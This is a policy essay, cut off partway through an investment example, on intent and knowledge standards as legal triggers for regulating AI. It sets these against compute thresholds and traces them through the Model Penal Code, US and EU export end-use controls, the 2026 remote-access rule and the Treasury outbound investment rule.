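# Intent and Knowledge Standards as Legal Triggers for Regulating Dangerous AI Development

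## What intent and knowledge triggers are, and why thresholds leave a gap

A law on dangerous AI might cover every model whose training takes more than a set number of computing operations. Or it might cover anyone who trains a model of any size knowing that it will serve a weapons programme. An official can apply the first rule using a figure from the developer's records, but has to establish what the developer knew to apply the second.

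A trigger is the fact that brings a person or activity under a legal duty or prohibition. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, and a capability threshold on what the model can do. Intent and knowledge triggers depend on what a person intends or knows. Governments have long used them to control exports, biological weapons and payments to terrorists, because the same machine tool, microbe or bank transfer can be used for harmless or deadly purposes. Rules for frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly started with compute thresholds.

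### The ladder of mental states

"Intent" and "knowledge" have narrower meanings in criminal law than in conversation, and replacing one with the other can change whom a statute covers. The standard American terms come from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many states have adopted its four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these four and requires no proof of any mental state.

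Suppose a small company trains a chemistry model for a client that turns out to run a laboratory for a state's chemical weapons programme. The client uses the model to find new nerve agents. These facts stay the same for each level of intent or knowledge, and only the company's state of mind changes.

The company acts with **purpose** if it is trying to arm the programme, for example because its founders support the regime. Most statutes call this intent, and some also count a result as intended if the person foresaw it as virtually certain.

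If the founders want only the fee, but the client has told them what the model is for, they act with **knowledge**. The Code requires awareness of a fact or, for a result, awareness that it is practically certain to follow, even if the person dislikes that result. For existing facts, awareness of a high probability is also enough, unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue. US export rules define knowledge similarly, and courts apply a related doctrine, wilful blindness, to people who deliberately avoid confirming what they believe is probably true.

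**Recklessness** covers founders who were never told about any weapons work but suspect it. They notice that the client keeps asking for compounds ranked by lethality and pays through a company with no website. They think weapons work is a real possibility and sign anyway. Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The word "unjustifiable" matters for AI because almost any capable model carries some risk of misuse, so a court would have to weigh that risk against the model's benefits.

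In the case of **negligence**, the company receives the same odd requests and nobody there thinks about them, though a reasonable person would have seen the danger. The Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care, so ordinary carelessness is not a crime. Regulatory statutes often use a similar test, "reason to know", which is met when the company had facts from which a reasonable person would have inferred the truth or asked further.

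Under **strict liability**, the company is liable even if it checked the client's papers and visited its laboratory but was fooled by a skilled forgery. The Code largely confines strict liability to minor violations. A compute threshold works in much the same way, since its duties apply to anyone who crosses it, whatever they intended or knew.

The mental state that a legislature picks is a minimum, because proof of a more culpable one always satisfies it. A statute that requires recklessness therefore also covers the founders who wanted the nerve agents made. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code's default is recklessness.

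### Whose mind, about what, and with what effect

A legislature has to decide whose state of mind counts, as well as which state of mind to require. A company has no mind of its own, so a court must attribute to it what its people thought, and the engineer who read the client's messages may know things that the executive who signed the contract does not. Often the states of mind of two parties matter. In the chemistry case, the client has the weapons purpose, and the company at most knows of it. A rule that requires the company itself to have that purpose would not cover the founders who wanted only the fee.

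Laws also differ in what the mental state must be about. The Code attaches a mental state to each element of an offence separately, so a statute can require knowledge of one fact and much less about another. The mental state may concern an end use, such as making nerve agents, or a user, such as a particular military institute, whatever that institute does with the model. Other laws depend on the purpose for which someone designed a tool, or on a result that a researcher expects from an experiment. A company can meet one of these standards without meeting another, for example if it knows exactly who its client is but has no idea what the client does.

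Finally, the mental state must have some legal effect. It can create a duty, such as to report or apply for a licence, make an act an offence, or raise the penalty for an act that is already unlawful. It can also exempt someone from a prohibition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected.

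### Why lawmakers chose thresholds, and where they fail

Counting operations is easy by comparison. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, gives six reasons for using training compute. More compute generally yields a more capable model, and nobody can train a leading model without it. It is an objective number, which developers can estimate before a run and outsiders can verify afterwards. And because large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The European Union's AI Act, also in force, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

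Another argument for thresholds, which anyone who favours intent rules has to answer, is that large models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted. During the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The Institute's article argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, as with a car that either crashes or does not. If an ability surprises its own developer, the developer neither intended it nor knew of it, so a purpose or knowledge rule does not apply, but a compute rule still does.

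Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another paper from the Institute, warns that definitions with nested proxies tend to drift from their original purpose. Better algorithms are the main cause of drift here. The compute article cites research finding that algorithmic gains have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in roughly two and a half years, and a fixed threshold will miss it.

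This happened to US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the Institute's words, "ineffective at best".

Regularly updating the thresholds would help, but California made that slow. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change them.

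A capability threshold avoids the drift by testing for the dangerous ability itself. But good tests are hard to build, and a developer generally cannot run them until it has trained the model, which leaves time to regulate release but very little chance to regulate development. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to address this problem. Alongside its compute line, it covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024. This test is close to the negligence rung because it depends on what a reasonable person would foresee. The legislature dropped the test, and the final bill narrowed the definition by requiring a model to pass both the compute line and a training cost of $100 million.

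Thresholds can also lose their advantage of certainty if they are kept secret. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit certain cutting-edge models for voluntary federal review 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* objects that if the government classifies the thresholds, researchers will not know whether the order covers the models they are training.

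The Institute's paper on definitions also discusses "epistemic elements", which separate well-understood models from poorly understood ones. Despite the name, they are not knowledge triggers, because they don't depend on what a developer knew or wanted. The paper draws on the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a chemical counts as new if it is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Similarly, an AI model would leave the "frontier" category once regulators grew familiar with it.

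### Most Claude models fall under the line

This drift is already happening. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how the company trains its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported.

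SB 53, by comparison, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Anthropic's figure also includes those stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so the comparison looks fair. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. The law was designed on the assumption that those few were the ones to worry about, but a year later, leading models fell below the threshold.

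Anthropic can still be covered by the law. "Most" leaves room for its strongest models to exceed 10²⁶, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN, and training a single model over that threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But many of the duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents that involve one. The statute only encourages it to report incidents with its other models.

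Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, and that regulation should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, so a threshold a hundred times lower would impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

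Both objections have merit. At the nine-month doubling rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about two and a half years of algorithmic progress, and each further cut brings in more companies whose models are harmless. The compute article advises treating the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny. It also suggests that courts might use compute as evidence that a harm was foreseeable, in which case a large training run would help prove negligence.

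### An early hybrid: Executive Order 14110

Some compute rules already contain an intent test. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what it called dual-use foundation models, according to the law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower because a small, specialised model can be dangerous.

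The intent test was included because there are no operations to count before a training run begins, so a government that wants advance notice has to rely on the developer's plans. The Commerce Department's proposed rule made the test more exact. Its draft text in AGORA would have required quarterly notice from anyone who was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal.

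California's SB 53 keeps a narrower version of the idea. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute. The executive order, by contrast, could reach a company before training started if the company had shown its plans.

In both, the required intent is to train a very large model, not to cause harm. A laboratory planning such a model to study cancer would meet the test. The chemistry company would not, even if its founders wanted the nerve agents made, because they never planned to train a model using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations.

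## Export controls: knowing what an item or service will be used for

US export law might still cover the chemistry company. The Export Administration Regulations govern most exports of commercial goods, software and technology from the United States, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. If the client's laboratory is abroad and the founders know what it makes, they would need a licence before sending it the model, even though the model is small and appears on no control list.

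### Listed items and end-use controls

Exporters first check whether an item is on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical features. A listed item may need a licence depending on where it is going. The exporter's state of mind makes no difference at this stage. Advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 are on the list, so an exporter who ships one to China needs a licence whether the buyer plans to use it to read hospital scans or simulate missiles. Some exports that need a licence can still go ahead. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged applications to send certain chips to China case by case.

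Many commercial products are unlisted, or need no licence for the destination in question. The exporter must then check part 744 of the Regulations, which contains the end-use controls, also called catch-alls. Section 744.4, for example, requires a licence for any item subject to the Regulations if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical or biological weapons. Other sections cover nuclear weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. A broad version of these controls dates from 1991. The government removed a number of items from the list at the same time, according to a letter from the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a trade group, in BIS's *Record of Comments*.

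Part 744 also covers services. Section 744.6 bars "U.S. persons" from supporting the same weapons and military-intelligence uses without a licence. The term includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such a use. An American consultant in Dubai may therefore need a licence even if they ship nothing.

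End-use controls are now the main export rule for trained models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a list entry for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Software and technology that anyone can freely obtain fall outside the Regulations, so the controls on items matter mostly for weights that a developer keeps private.

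### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the Regulations defines knowledge to include "positive knowledge", which means knowing that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. The founders have positive knowledge if the client has told them about the nerve agents. Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", in the text reproduced by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. Under the definition, officials and courts can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning facts. Without that rule, the definition would be hard to enforce, because few exporters write down that a customer is probably building weapons.

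Section 772.1 is broader than the Model Penal Code's high-probability rule in two ways. It covers future events as well as existing facts, and most of what a supplier could know about a model's use concerns the future. It also lacks the Code's exception for people who actually believe otherwise. A sincere belief would still be useful evidence, because someone who is convinced that a customer is harmless is hardly aware of a high probability that it is dangerous.

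The definition treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "knowledge". Reason to know is usually an objective test, but in the export rules the phrase appears to require actual awareness. The definition's history supports this reading. The Coalition's letter traces it to the 1988 amendments to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, where it replaced a "reason to know" test. Congress's conference report on those amendments said that mere negligence would not amount to knowledge.

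The reckless founders, who suspect weapons work and sign anyway, are a harder case. They think weapons work is a real possibility, but they are not aware that it is highly probable. Still, they know about the requests for compounds ranked by lethality and the client's odd payments, and they have chosen to disregard both. An official could infer knowledge from that evidence, so in practice the export standard covers some people whom the Code would call reckless.

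### Red flags and government notices

A red flag is a circumstance that should make a supplier question the stated use or user. BIS guidance, published as a supplement to the Regulations, gives examples such as a customer with little business background, or a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Without a red flag, exporters can rely on what the customer tells them and have no general duty to investigate. Once a red flag comes to their attention, they have to ask about the end use, the user and the destination, and then reassess everything they know. If the answers explain the red flag, they can go ahead. If not, they should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. Exporters who proceed anyway "run the risk of having had 'knowledge'".

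The guidance also tells firms not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they plan to use the product. Such a policy does not protect a firm from liability and usually increases the penalty. An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's.

BIS states that the guidance does not change or interpret the Regulations, so ignoring a red flag is not in itself an offence. The guidance mainly creates evidence. A supplier who asks questions either gets a good explanation or learns something that makes the weapons use harder to deny, and one who sees the flag and refuses to ask has wilfully avoided the facts. The guidance works less well against a negligent company whose staff read the client's requests without thinking about them. They had a duty to check, but it is doubtful that any of them was aware of a high probability of weapons use.

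BIS can require a licence without showing that the supplier knew or suspected anything beforehand. Under several sections of part 744, it may inform a company that a particular export, or any export of a certain kind, needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a prohibited use. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice. The company then needs a licence for whatever the notice covers, even if it is sure that its customers are innocent.

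The US government has used such notices on AI chips. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed a licence requirement on exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and that the government had cited the risk of military use. A similar notice in April 2025 covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Notices are quick and leave little room for argument about anyone's state of mind. But an individual notice binds only the company that receives it, and the government has to spot the danger first. A supplier who has knowledge cannot use the absence of a notice as a defence.

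### The failed attempt to lower the standard

In October 2004 BIS proposed an objective test of knowledge in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). A company would have had knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was "more likely than not". This threshold would have replaced "high probability". The proposal would also have let officials infer knowledge from evidence other than conscious disregard and wilful avoidance, and would have expanded the list of red flags from 12 to 23.

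In return, a company that resolved its red flags and reported them to BIS before shipping would get a safe harbour from enforcement over those flags, unless it actually knew of the problem. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

BIS maintained that the new definition was only a clarification. It argued that exporters with facts suggesting a weapons use already applied for a licence or gave up the sale, without considering whether the probability of that use was high or merely above half.

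Most of the companies and trade groups that wrote in disagreed. Computer Associates, a software company, argued that the law defines negligence by a reasonable-person test, so BIS would be punishing negligence under the name of knowledge. The Coalition equated "high probability" with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard of proof well above 51%, and warned that the new test might in practice come close to strict liability. The comparison is loose, because "high probability" describes what the exporter believed, while a standard of proof describes how sure a court must be. But the Coalition was right that the change would have been substantive. The negligent company in the chemistry example probably does not have "knowledge" now, but probably would have had it under the proposal.

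Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, called knowledge an "anthropomorphic concept" that fits poorly with a multinational company, where thousands of employees in 90 or more countries each hold some of the information about customers. To behave like one reasonable person, the company would have to collect and connect that information in time to stop suspect orders. Sun considered this impractical for cheap products sold in large volumes. It suggested a simpler safe harbour, under which a company selling low-risk items would only have to screen buyers against the government's lists of restricted parties. AI developers that sell access to a model over the internet are in a similar position. They have far more customers than any exporter had in 2004, but they also have automated tools for reading what those customers ask.

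Commenters also disliked the safe harbour. Computer Associates described it as a second round of licensing, and others predicted that hardly any firms would use it. The SBA Office of Advocacy objected separately in *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004), asking the Commerce Department to study the effect on small firms.

BIS withdrew the whole proposal on 18 October 2006. After receiving 18 comments, it concluded that the changes would neither clarify exporters' duties nor make the rules more effective, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2006). The high-probability definition remained in place. The list of red flags still grew to 19 by October 2023, and several of the additions concern advanced chips and supercomputers.

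### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025, the government applied these old rules to AI training in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement is guidance and creates no new regulation. In its opening, BIS explained that some activities may need a licence under part 744 when there is knowledge that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It then gave three examples:

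- A supplier exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- A cloud provider or similar company already has the chips and transfers them within a country, knowing that the recipient will train models for such a company.
- A US person provides support or performs a service, knowing that it will be used for, or may assist, training for such a company.

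None of the examples mentions weapons or military intelligence. In each, the supplier knows where the customer is headquartered, which is a fact about the user. The opening concerns the end use of the finished model, and a supplier can easily know one without the other.

On a narrow reading, the condition in the opening applies to each example, so the supplier needs a licence only if it also knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use. On a broad reading, training for a Chinese company is enough to require a licence, because BIS has already decided that such training could serve the Chinese military. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* proposes a middle course, in which training for a company from one of these countries is a red flag that the supplier has to investigate. The supplier then decides whether it has knowledge of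 a prohibited use, taking the red flag into account.

The two-step reading is legally the most convincing. BIS tied the examples to the catch-all controls in part 744, and a policy statement cannot remove a condition in the regulation. But a company that relies on this narrow reading and does nothing is not safe. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US items, for training models that "could support" these uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

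### What the gap means for a cloud provider and an engineer

Suppose a data-centre company in Japan buys 300 H100 chips from an American supplier and rents them to a Shanghai retailer that wants to train a shopping assistant. The supplier needs a licence under the end-use controls on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. Under the two-step approach, the supplier has to ask what the retailer is training and for whom, and can ship the chips if the answers are credible.

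The Japanese company's own position is less clear, because renting out a chip does not move it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export. The rental would fit the second example in the policy statement only if BIS treated it as a change in the chips' end use or end user. An American cloud provider faces a further rule, because it is a US person and its service may count as support.

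Now suppose the customer is a Beijing laboratory that plans to train a general-purpose model and release it for anyone to download. The cloud provider may think it highly probable that some military-intelligence unit will eventually use the model. Section 772.1 covers future events, so a strict official could treat this belief as knowledge. On that reading, nearly every powerful open model would have a prohibited end use, wherever its developer was based. A more sensible rule would require more specific knowledge, such as knowledge of a contract with the unit or a version built for it, but the statement does not address this. The same problem would affect any law that depends on knowing what a general-purpose model will be used for.

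An American engineer employed by the Japanese company has even less information. The third example covers work that "may assist" the training, which would include tuning the cluster or fixing a failed run. If the Shanghai retailer really is building a shopping assistant, section 744.6 does not apply, because the work doesn't assist a weapons or military-intelligence use. A cautious lawyer might still tell the engineer to stay away from the project, because under the broad reading the retailer's address would decide whether the rule applies. The engineer could ask who the customer is, but probably can't check the answer, and can't carry out the company's screening procedures alone.

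### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes much of this uncertainty for large data centres. It is an interim final rule, so it is already law while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

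The rule creates section 744.24. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and related items if the supplier knows that they will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The supplier does not have to know of any link to weapons or military intelligence, so the requirement applies even if the computing power is used for a shopping assistant.

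"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% efficiency, 760 H100s would need roughly ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that make a model "frontier" under California's SB 53. The export rule therefore covers clusters much too small to train a frontier model. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

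The table applies the different tests to the Japanese company, assuming that all its H100s work for the Chinese customer.

| Situation | May 2025 statement, narrow reading | May 2025 statement, broad reading | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships 300 chips for a shopping assistant | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| Supplier ships 2,000 chips for a shopping assistant | No licence | Licence | Licence |
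| Supplier ships 300 chips and knows the model is for military intelligence | Licence | Licence | Below the threshold, but the older controls still apply |
| American engineer tunes the shopping assistant | No licence | Licence | Not directly covered |

The new section keeps the definition of knowledge but changes what the supplier must know. A customer's headquarters and the size of its order appear in contracts and company registers, so officials can prove them far more easily than the future use of a model. But the rule also covers a great deal of harmless commercial training. It continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre that served only Japanese clients starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese client, that change of use can require a licence, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original export.

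Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chip supplies, perhaps because BIS has a weaker legal basis for penalising the rental itself. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about the legality of past deployments contestable, and Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

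The rule also appears to leave out chips that have never left the United States, since it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS control remote access to listed technology directly. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS would first have to find that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. This condition does not depend on what the cloud provider knows.

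The act was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Senator McCormick's office, in a press release promoting the Senate version (2025), said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on remote American chips. The November rule shows that BIS can do a good deal without the act by regulating the supply of hardware. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, makes the more careful claim that existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power. IAPS supports the legislation but considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

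### Civil and criminal penalties

US export law sets different standards for civil and criminal penalties. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving fault, and a federal appeals court upheld this approach under an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, which generally means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors have to meet this higher standard when they charge people with diverting chips.

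Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company that ships an H100 to China without a licence because it misread the control list is liable even if the mistake was honest. Under end-use controls, however, an item may need a licence only when the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A supplier without that knowledge has not broken the rule, so BIS must prove knowledge even in a civil case. It does not have to prove that the supplier knew about the licence requirement. The founders who knew about the nerve agents but had never heard of part 744 could therefore face a civil penalty, but would have an argument against a criminal one.

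Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Act also sets a maximum civil penalty of $300,000 per violation, which BIS had raised to $374,474 for inflation by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a $25 million shipment of chips, the civil maximum would be $50 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which may hurt a hardware supplier more than any fine.

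Under guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the starting penalty is up to the full value of the transaction for an ordinary violation and up to the statutory maximum for an egregious one. Voluntary disclosure halves these limits, while BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The lower penalty gives a company a reason to look for evidence of what its staff knew, although the same evidence might help prosecutors if the violation was wilful.

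### The European Union's test

The EU's catch-all is in Article 4 of its dual-use export law, Regulation 2021/821. It covers unlisted items for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that were themselves exported without permission.

As in the United States, national authorities can inform an exporter that an item needs authorisation. Without such a notice, an exporter who is "aware" that the item is intended for one of these uses must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Under the American rule, the exporter's knowledge triggers the licence requirement without an official decision.

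The Regulation does not define "aware", and Article 4 has no equivalent of the American language on high probability. In October 2024 guidelines on a neighbouring article about surveillance technology, the European Commission interpreted the word as positive knowledge. It said that the mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but that exporters must still take steps to assess the risk. If the same meaning applies in Article 4, an exporter who thinks a weapons use is highly probable, but is not sure, might have knowledge under the American rules without being "aware" under the Regulation.

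Article 4 lets member states set a lower threshold, requiring authorisation when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use. In a country that has adopted this option, there would be little dispute that the rule covers the reckless founders. It might also cover the negligent ones, since a person can have grounds for a suspicion that they never form.

The EU rule on services is narrower than the American one. Article 8 applies a similar awareness test to technical assistance, but only for items on the EU's control list. A European engineer who knowingly helps a weapons laboratory train a model on unlisted equipment would fall outside Article 8, while an American doing the same work would need a licence under section 744.6.

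## The US outbound investment rule: intended use combined with computing thresholds

Export controls mostly concern goods, software and services, but since 2 January 2025 a separate US rule has restricted investment in Chinese technology companies. The Treasury Department administers the rule (31 CFR Part 850), which carries out an executive order that President Biden issued in August 2023. According to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order responded to the money and less tangible help that American investors bring to companies in China, Hong Kong and Macau.

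The rule applies to US persons who invest in companies from those places that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It covers share purchases, joint ventures, new subsidiaries and some loans. It bans some of these investments and requires investors to notify Treasury of others within 30 days of completion.

### Which AI systems trigger the rule

An AI system triggers part 850 if it meets any one of the rule's intended-use tests or compute thresholds. The table follows the text in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024).

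| Test | Investment prohibited | Investment notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The system is "designed to be exclusively used for" such a use, or the company "intends" it "to be used for" one | The system is "designed to be used for" such a use but does not meet any test for a ban |
| Other intended uses | None | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) or control of robots |
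| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ "using primarily biological sequence data" | More than 10²³ operations |

Military use has a broad meaning in the regulation. Examples include target identification and the design of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also combat logistics and maintenance.

"Designed" and "intends" are different tests. An official can often work out what a system is designed for by examining it, but has to infer intention from the company's plans and dealings. In the ban, the word "exclusively" limits only the design test. A company that plans twenty civilian uses and one military use therefore falls under the ban, because it intends the military one. The design test for notifiable transactions adds few cases, since a company that designs a system partly for an army nearly always intends the army to use it, and the ban already covers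 that. The test might still cover a company that built a targeting feature, lost the military contract and now sells only to civilian customers.

The rule bans investment in large models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The threshold for biological models is ten times lower, a much smaller gap than in Executive Order 14110. An investment in a Chinese protein model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations is therefore notifiable but not banned, although an American model of that size would have exceeded the executive order's reporting threshold.

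A notifiable investment becomes prohibited if the Chinese company appears on certain government lists, including BIS's Entity List, whatever its model is intended to do.

The rule also limits what counts as developing an AI system. A company that builds an app on someone else's model is covered only if it does something such as redesigning or substantially modifying that model. Fine-tuning a model purely for internal, non-commercial use does not count, unless it is for military, intelligence or surveillance work, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. This implies that fine-tuning a large model for sale can count, even if the company did not pay for the original training run.

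### What the investor has to know

The intended-use tests concern the Chinese company's intentions, but the duty falls on the American investor. The duty applies if the investor knows that the company engages in an activity the rule covers, even if the investor does not share the military purpose.

Whether the compute thresholds apply also depends on the investor's knowledge. A developer usually knows how much compute its own training run used, but an investor in that company may not. The rule does not cover an investment if the investor neither knows nor has reason to know that the company's model was trained with more than 10²³ operations, and no other test applies.

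Section 850.216 defines knowledge in three ways. The first two, actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, closely follow the export rules. The third is "reason to know", which appears to require actual awareness under the export rules. But Treasury's rule lists it separately, and section 850.104 makes it objective by counting information that an investor "could have had through a reasonable and diligent inquiry". A negligent investor can therefore have knowledge under part 850 on facts that would probably not be enough under the export rules.

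The "reason to know" branch covers only existing facts, while the other two branches also cover future events. But an intention is an existing fact, so if a company already plans to sell to the army in three years, an investor can have reason to know of the plan today.

Treasury judges the inquiry on all the circumstances. The regulation does not prescribe a questionnaire, but it lists what officials will consider:

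- what the investor asked the company, and whether it sought non-public information
- which contractual assurances it obtained or tried to obtain
- whether it checked public sources and commercial databases, and whether they matched what the company had told it
- whether it deliberately avoided finding out
- any warning signs, such as evasive answers.

A contractual assurance that the company does no military work is useful evidence, but it does not provide a safe harbour. It would be weak evidence if the company's website listed an air force among its customers. A company's refusal to give the assurance is a warning sign. If the investor makes no proper inquiry, Treasury may conclude that the investor had reason to know any facts that would have brought the investment under the rule. Exporters, by contrast, have no general duty to investigate.

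The rule's text is stricter on one point than this account suggests, because the investor only has to know that the company does something on either list, prohibited or notifiable. The definition of a prohibited transaction adds no separate knowledge requirement. If an investor knows that a company makes software for robots, which is notifiable, but has no way to discover that it also has a secret military project, the rule read literally bans the investment. Treasury could still decline to impose a penalty.

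### A small model with a military pitch

Suppose a California fund plans to pay $2 million for a stake in a start-up in Hangzhou. The start-up's model estimates crop yields from satellite images and took 4 × 10²² operations to train, below every threshold. But the founders propose, in a pitch to China's defence ministry, using the model to pick out ships as missile targets.

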